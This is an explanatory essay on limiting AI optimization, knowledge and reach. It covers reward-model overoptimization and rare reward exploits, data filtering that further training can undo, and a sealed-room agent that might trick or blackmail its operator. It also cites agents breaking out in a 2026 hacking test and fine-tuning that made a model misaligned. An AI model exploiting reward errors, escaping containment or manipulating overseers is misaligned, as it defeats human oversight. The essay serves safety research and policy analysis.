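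Suppose the original model's rewards have a heavy tail, with a 1/t³ chance of exceeding t. A new model could behave like the original 99% of the time and exploit a reward error worth more than 1,000 the other 1%. Its average reward would rise by more than 10, while its KL divergence from the original would be only about 0.15 nats. If it instead exploited errors worth more than 1,000,000 in one of every 100,000 answers, it would get the same gain with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the original model's rewards followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

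A penalty can hardly discourage behavior that barely increases it. The average reward can rise without limit while the model becomes no more useful, since it behaves like the original nearly all the time. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, where "catastrophic" means that optimization brings no real improvement, although the rare exploits could also be harmful.

They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can make the model as useful as one likes. To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, using random text, text from Llama 7B-chat and text that a search program had optimized for high reward. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. If a model had given the search's best text as 1% of its answers, its average reward would have risen by less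 than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13 nats. They couldn't search every possible text, and they expect future rewards may be heavy-tailed, as many real-world quantities are.

Light tails don't explain the decline in true quality that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues think quality declined because errors and usefulness aren't independent, and answers with large errors tend to be worse than ordinary ones. They conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked so well.

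One alternative is to limit the range of the reward. This removes the heavy tail and works well for some video games, where researchers have long clipped changes in score to between −1 and 1. But it can also create a new error. For example, if a trading system's reward stops falling once losses reach $1 million, the system has no reason to prefer losing $1 million to losing $1 billion.

Quantilizers and best-of-n limit how much more likely any answer can become, which prevents a rare exploit from becoming common but doesn't guarantee that the chosen answers are good. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error in the reward has a much heavier tail than usefulness, answers chosen for exceeding a very high reward threshold are on average no more useful than the baseline. A quantilizer with a tiny q chooses answers in a similar way, so when the error is this heavy-tailed, it would add risk for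 almost no benefit.

Other methods improve the proxy. Aouad and colleagues cite work that combines several reward models or lowers the scores of answers the models are uncertain about. These methods reduce overoptimization, but according to one of the studies, combining models doesn't eliminate it. Developers can also collect fresh human judgments as the model changes. In Gao and colleagues' fitted formula, splitting the distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β × d × ln k to the gain if α and β stay the same across rounds. Marklund and colleagues also favor learning preferences continuously, because constraining a system limits what it can achieve.

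Writers at Forethought propose a different kind of restraint: making an AI that is averse to risk and values each additional gain less than the last. Suppose it values resources at the square root of their quantity. A 1% chance of 1,000,000 units is then worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, while a certain 400 units is worth 20, so it would take the 400. Such an AI would find a gamble on seizing power less attractive. Unlike a quantilizer, it still maximizes its expected score, so it could go to great lengths to make its 400 units slightly more certain.

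### When to optimize harder instead

Drexler advises nearly the opposite. He wants developers to include the costs in a bounded objective and then optimize harder to remove off-task capabilities and side effects. Which advice is better depends mostly on how the score can be wrong, so the two conflict less than they seem to.

Some scores are exact. For example, a matrix multiplication method that needs 48 multiplications is better than one that needs 49, so stopping the search early has no benefit. Many of the resource measures Drexler wants to include, such as memory, running time and model size, are also exact counts. If they cover all the resources the system can use, a harder search has no error to exploit.

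Other scores are predictions. Drexler's penalty for side effects relies on a model of human approval, which, like a reward model, is a learned proxy that can be overoptimized. His advice can therefore be right for one part of an objective and wrong for another. For example, the developer of a translation service could optimize very hard for small size and low running costs, but limit optimization for predicted customer satisfaction to choosing the best of six drafts.

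A developer who isn't sure whether a score is reliable can test it by optimizing at several strengths, having people judge a sample of the results each time, and stopping when the judgments no longer improve. The judgments have to stay out of training, or the system will be optimized for them too. If the judgments keep improving at every strength the developer can test, Drexler's advice is better.

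Such tests find common problems but often miss rare ones. If a system does something disastrous once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 500 has about a 5% chance of containing an example. For rare disasters, a quantilizer's bound gives more protection than a test, as long as the baseline is safe and the system isn't making a long chain of separate choices. If no safe baseline exists, or the task needs far more optimization than a baseline could justify, developers have to limit what the system's mistakes can affect.

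## Limiting breadth, and which limit suits which risk

Developers can make a system narrower by controlling what it learns or what it can affect. Most laws and proposals that limit AI combine both methods, usually with a measure of training compute as well.

### Keeping subjects out of the training data

Many developers filter material on dangerous subjects out of pretraining data, the text from which a language model first learns, because a model can't easily reproduce information it wasn't trained on.

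Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, aiming for models that understood biology but not medicine. A small classifier marked the medical passages in a large collection of educational web text. It used the words on both sides of each word, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. They then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, some without the documents marked as medical and others on those documents with only the medical words removed.

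Removing words worked better than removing whole documents, since a harmless article may contain just a few medical sentences. The largest model trained with words removed predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as someone guessing. They got slightly worse at biology, which is closely related to medicine, and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, although even the largest was far smaller than commercial models.

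In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied a subject closer to the real danger: dual-use biology, or knowledge that could help either medicine or weapons. They removed text about it from the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A word list picked out documents containing at least two suspicious terms, and a classifier then decided which of those to drop. The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as training did. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the list caught, about 8% of the total. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, with no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

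Anyone who can download a model's parameters can also train it further. O'Brien and colleagues simulated such an attack with up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of related text. Their filtered models withstood more than ten times as much further training as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after the models had learned it. They note that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, but suspect that an attacker would find it harder to get good data, which takes expert work to assemble, than to run the training.

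Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that the model finds with a search tool. It seems to work on precise knowledge but not on tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency doesn't depend on knowing anything in particular.

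Results for narrow scientific models are less encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on protein sequences without the viral ones. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins while leaving them about as good at predicting others, and the gap widened as the models grew. But a little further training on the missing data restored the lost performance. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also have to control access to the models or the data. They note that their tests measure prediction, not the ability to cause harm.

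Filtering is therefore most effective when the developer keeps the parameters private or the missing data is hard to get. For a model that anyone can download, it provides some delay. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still treats such measures as the natural first step, since they change the product itself. Getting them right is slow, however. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive and error-prone, because researchers have to train a model before they can see what a filter did.

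### Subjects that don't separate

Medicine and biology can be separated fairly cleanly, but other pairs of subjects may not be. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous abilities that are closely tied to useful ones. Its example is offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity, which overlap because someone who repairs flaws in software has to recognize them first.

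Even when filtering removes a subject from a model, it does so for every user, including the doctors and virologists who need it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes giving different users different amounts of breadth from one training run. The method adds a small module to an ordinary network for each sensitive subject. Text on virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared part of the network, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. A provider can then switch the module on for a vaccine laboratory and off for everyone else.

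Roland and colleagues tried this on a model of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Switching a module off worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. Four modules allow 16 combinations, and filtering would need a training run for each. The researchers compared five of the combinations, so their method took a fifth as much training compute as filtering.

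The separation is not complete. In a test on children's stories, a model without the module for stories about deadlines did as well on them as an ordinary model that was 61% of the way through training. With separate filtering, the figure was 65%. The ability presumably remains because a story about a deadline uses much the same language as any other. Roland and colleagues also tested resistance only against an attacker with about half a million tokens of data, and they expect an attacker with more data to recover part of what is missing.

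### Separating learning from knowledge

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed a more radical approach four years before his report on AI services. MDL stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest complete description of something. He assumed that AI systems could already improve other AI systems and that nobody understood their inner workings. People could then ask such a system for a smaller copy of itself instead of a smarter one, as long as the copy could still learn whatever a teacher gave it.

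Compressing a system this way would remove whatever it could later learn from a course. Vocabulary would go because it takes up a lot of space, is easy to teach, and can't be guessed from a general ability to learn languages, which doesn't indicate whether the words should be Chinese, English or Klingon. History and most of biology would go for the same reason, as would any detailed plan for acting on the outside world, since it would need specific facts about that world.

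The result would be an expert learner that knows almost nothing. Its operators would then teach it only what its specialty needs and record what they taught, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. A system that designs hypersonic aircraft would learn aerodynamics and materials but no politics. Operators could then squeeze the trained specialist again to remove its ability to learn, and restart it from a saved copy after each job so that it didn't accumulate information from its tasks. An AI agent that keeps a file of notes between sessions does accumulate such information.

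The first difficulty Drexler saw is that a system might infer what nobody taught it. The limits of inference are sometimes clear, as with the protein models, which mostly failed to infer the missing viral families from the others. But he thought those limits could be "extraordinarily hard to judge" for everyday knowledge of the world. The second difficulty is that people could combine safe specialist systems into a risky one, so someone would have to examine the whole as well as the parts.

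Drexler observed that machine learning already separated learning from knowledge, because a short program could turn gigabytes of data into a trained network. Since 2015, it has become obvious that this separation has a drawback. Today's language models learn new tasks from a few thousand examples largely because they have already been trained on so much text, whereas an untrained network learns slowly. Drexler's scheme starts from a system that learns quickly without prior knowledge, which nobody has yet built. The nearest available substitute is filtering a subject out of a broad model.

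### Limits on reach

Restricting reach is simpler. An operator can give a coding agent a copy of the files instead of the originals, cut its network connection, cap its spending, or require a person to approve each change. Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the permissions its job requires. Drexler applies similar thinking to neural networks, arguing that people who can't read what a network has learned can still restrict the information and resources that enter or leave it.

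These limits require few resources and an operator can adjust them daily, but that also means a manager who finds the approvals tedious may turn them off. A capable system may also find a gap that its operators missed, and people carry its output outside whatever boundary the operators have drawn.

### A general agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) shows how much a limit on reach might achieve if it held perfectly. The paper describes an agent with no limit on its knowledge or search. The agent considers every computable theory of how the world works, favors those that fit its experience, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Such an agent would ordinarily be dangerous, since one reliable way to get maximum reward forever is to take control of whoever gives the reward.

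Cohen and colleagues put the agent's computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. Opening the door automatically ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn zero. The agent maximizes only the current episode's reward. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the episode's rewards are final. Seizing power outside therefore can't raise its score, even if it can find a way to do so.

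This argument holds only if the agent believes its reward works this way. It might instead adopt the theory that its reward is whatever number is in the computer's memory, even after someone tampers with that memory next week. Both theories predict the same rewards as long as nobody tampers, so the agent can't tell from experience which is right. If it adopts the second, it could gain reward by tricking the operator into arranging the tampering after leaving.

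Their solution uses the agent's starting beliefs. A theory that tracks the outside world during an episode should need more memory than one that tracks only the room. They give each theory an initial weight proportional to

β^ℓ,

where ℓ is the memory it uses during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, a theory that needs 20 more units of memory starts with about a millionth of the weight. Assuming that dangerous theories really do need more memory, they prove that the chance of the agent eventually settling on harmless theories for good approaches certainty as β gets closer to zero. They also prove that it ends up earning at least as much reward as a human mentor who guides it early on, and they expect it to do far better.

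The agent is broad in knowledge and competence and optimizes as hard as its theory allows, so its safety comes from an objective that stops at the end of the episode and from very narrow reach until then. The design supports Drexler's view that strong optimization can be safe when the objective is bounded.

It is far from usable, because no computer could run the algorithm, which has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. The guarantee applies only in the long run, and Cohen and colleagues offer informal reasons for expecting good behavior before that. They acknowledge that the agent would aim for convincing answers, not necessarily correct ones. To help the operators become better judges, they suggest asking the agent in the next episode for the best argument that its last proposal will fail. They consider blackmail a more serious concern, since the agent could threaten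 damage outside to get a high reward. They still don't think blackmail is extremely dangerous, because an operator can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

Sealing the room removes the agent's motive to take over, but ordinary bad answers could still do harm outside. Suppose the agent designs a water system for a city, and the operator takes the design outside. The agent has no reason to harm the city, but its only reason to protect it is that the operator might notice a flaw and lower the reward.

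The design also helps explain what went wrong in OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026. Those agents had a short, narrow task too, but they believed that a scorer outside their environment would judge them, and they could reach outside systems, so breaking out looked useful to them. Cohen and colleagues' argument holds only if nothing outside can affect the score and the agent knows this.

### How laws draw the line

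Regulators use properties they can write down because they can't inspect an AI system's beliefs or isolate commercial products. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 begins with breadth. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the provider markets it. A general model sold only as a translator therefore still meets the definition.

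Once a model counts as general-purpose, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Models in this category carry extra duties. A provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can add models below this threshold based on factors such as test results, the number of users and the tools a model can use.

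The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose, as a rough rule, if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. They exclude large models that can do only a narrow set of things, such as a speech transcription model trained with 10^24 operations. The presumption of systemic risk covers only general-purpose models, so a purely single-task model could pass 10^25 operations without triggering it. Other parts of the Act might still apply, because they regulate AI systems according to use, for example in hiring or medical devices.

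The United States briefly treated one kind of narrow model more strictly than general ones. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

| Rule or proposal | Training compute | Test of breadth |
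|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | over 10^25 | must be general-purpose |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | over 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | none for the higher line |
| California's 2025 law on frontier AI | over 10^26 | broad data, general output, adaptable to many tasks |
| MIRI's 2025 draft treaty | ban above 10^24 | the compute line does most of the work |
| Aguirre's 2025 proposal | ban above 10^27, plus a cap on running speed | stricter rules as autonomy, generality and intelligence combine |

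California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI bill in 2024 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, arguing that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. The law he signed a year later still applies to very large models with broad abilities, and it mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents.

### Barring the combination

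In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and argues that people should not build systems that are high in autonomy, generality and intelligence all at once. Developers could still build systems high in one or two of these, under requirements that tighten as the properties combine. He also proposes strict legal liability for developers of systems with all three, and hard caps of 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second for running.

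The proposal still allows a Go program that plays by itself, which is autonomous and intelligent but not general, and a chat model that only answers questions, which is general and somewhat intelligent but not very autonomous. It also allows most of what people currently want from AI, so it gives up less than a ban on any one property would.

A limit on autonomy is hard to enforce because autonomy is easy to add. A few pages of ordinary code can feed a chat model's answers back to it as instructions and connect it to a web browser, so a customer could exceed the limit a week after a developer releases a compliant system. Generality is also hard to score, since researchers who start from the same psychological theory disagree about how much motor skills should count. A regulator would have to settle those disputes before deciding what was illegal.

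Some companies describe a similar aim as a product plan. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, announced in November 2025 that it would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems that outperform people in particular fields and stay within set limits. Medical diagnosis was one of his first examples. A superhuman diagnostician has a narrow purpose, but it would need to know biology, chemistry, statistics and how patients describe their symptoms. If Microsoft builds it on a general model, it will also have very broad off-task capability. The plan would then depend on how the company restricts the system's reach, which people can't infer from the label "medical".

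### What compute caps miss

Training compute appeals to regulators because it is easy to count and only a few companies can afford the largest amounts, but it is a poor guide to the risk from small, narrow systems. The largest protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained took about 6 × 10^21 operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than a tenth of the 2023 order's threshold for biological models and about 1/1,800 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. These models aren't especially good with viral proteins, but better ones needn't be much larger.

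Compute caps also leave most run-time search unrestricted. If the trade-off that Jones found between training and search in Hex holds for other tasks, a developer just under a cap could use more compute on each answer to match a model trained with ten times the compute. Every use would need that extra compute, which limits how many people get the stronger version but does little to stop one determined user.

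Aguirre's cap on running speed deals with part of this. But at 10^20 operations a second, a system would perform 10^27 operations in about 116 days, as many as the largest training run he would allow, so a patient operator could still search very hard.

Changes after release may be the largest gap in compute thresholds. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 short examples, which took a tiny fraction of that compute. Compute thresholds roughly identify the companies that regulators should talk to, but they are a much weaker guide to what any particular system can do.

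### Whether restricted tools can compete

Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* raised a different problem for narrow systems. Some people had proposed building only tools, which give information and leave every action to a person. Gwern argued that agents would outcompete tools because an agent saves the time and wages of the person who would otherwise act on the tool's advice. He also argued that agents tend to become more capable, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and where to use its computing time, while people make those choices for a tool.

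In 2016, for example, DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centers, and staff applied them. By 2018, Google was letting the system change the settings itself. The tool had become a narrow agent. It could choose only settings within limits that the operators had fixed, and staff could take back control at any time.

Drexler answers both halves of Gwern's argument. He argues that choosing data and experiments is part of developing a system, and other services can do it, so the finished product doesn't have to. On speed, he grants that competition will push people to hand over fast, tactical decisions to AI, such as financial trades. He sees little pressure to hand over strategic decisions, where saving a few seconds brings almost no benefit and a mistake can be ruinous. For example, a board can take a week to choose among excellent plans written by AI.

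The second reply is persuasive for decisions that come up once a year. It is weaker for the many more frequent decisions in hiring, purchasing and software maintenance, where waiting for a person is expensive and no single mistake looks ruinous. Companies will probably give up approvals there first, and the cooling system is some evidence that the result can be acceptable if somebody sets the outer limits well.

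Gwern's case is mainly against limits on reach. A narrow agent beats a narrow tool, even if neither knows anything outside its task. Limits on knowledge face a separate pressure, because one broad model costs less than thousands of narrow ones serving the same purposes. A law that applied to every company would relieve both pressures within a country, but not between countries.

### Comparing the limits

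| | Limiting knowledge | Limiting reach | Limiting optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking it | tests can suggest a gap in knowledge but can't prove one | an inspector can read permissions and logs | needs an agreed baseline, unless the limit is a simple count of attempts |
| Cost to the developer | a small share of training compute, plus slow experiments | engineering and staff time for as long as the system runs | often less than nothing, because the system uses less compute |
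| Benefit lost | a whole subject, for everyone without special access | speed and automation | the best and rarest results |
| Ways round it | add the knowledge in a prompt or by further training | users or the system itself widen its access | take more samples, or chain many small choices |

A developer that keeps the model on its own computers can enforce all of these limits and change them as it learns. Once people can download the parameters, the developer no longer controls the model's permissions or how many answers users sample, so it can only ask users to respect limits on reach and run-time search. Of these limits, only missing knowledge still applies to downloaded copies, and it lasts until someone trains the knowledge back in.

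Capping search and filtering out a subject would harm different people. A cap on search would hurt a mathematician who uses a system like AlphaEvolve, where the score is exact and every wrong answer is harmless. A filter on virology wouldn't affect that work, but it would be a serious loss to a hospital. Roland and colleagues' modules could restore the hospital's access to virology, but someone would have to decide who deserves access and guard against stolen accounts.

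Substitution weakens every limit that only some developers adopt. If four companies filter out a subject and a fifth doesn't, people who want that subject will use the fifth company's system. This affects limits on reach least, since a hospital that restricts its own scheduling system is safer whatever other hospitals do.

### Which limit for which harm

Limits on a system's reach suit the risk of accidents. If a sensor fails at a dam, a mechanical stop on how far the gates can open in an hour limits the flood, whatever the control program does. Filtering the program's knowledge or capping its search would not help.

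Misuse is harder to address, because novices and experts need different kinds of help. Removing a dangerous subject from widely available models hinders novices, who depend on a broad system, and monitoring by the provider also helps. An expert may want only a single strong tool, which definitions based on generality don't cover and which falls far below most compute thresholds. The 2023 order's separate threshold for biological models did target such tools, though a threshold based on compute alone would still miss the smaller ones. Controlling who can get the tool and the specialized data behind it seems more promising than limiting how well it searches, since its legitimate users want strong search too.

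If an attacker uses a general model that a provider runs, a cap on attempts per request could make the attacker's hardest step slower and more visible. The cap would also slow honest researchers, and the attacker could get around it by spreading attempts over many accounts. A quantilizer also needs a safe baseline, but the baseline here is the behavior of someone who intends harm.

Limits on breadth or optimization power are least suited to gradual harm, because each system can be narrow and optimize weakly. A rule could instead limit how many decisions one system makes. In the hiring example, where 20 employers share one screening program, a good applicant has a 10% chance of being rejected by all of them. If half of the employers use a second program whose errors are independent, the chance falls to 1%. For feeds, it may matter more to add the harms people care about to the recommender's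 score and to count clicks over a shorter period, which reduces the recommender's incentive to change its users.

Aguirre designed his proposal for the case of a takeover, and it suits that risk well. A system probably needs both broad knowledge and strong search to succeed against resistance, so a reliable limit on either would help. But the knowledge involved is mostly about people and institutions, and it appears in nearly everything people write. Filtering it out would leave very little to train on, whereas a developer could filter out virology and still have a useful assistant.
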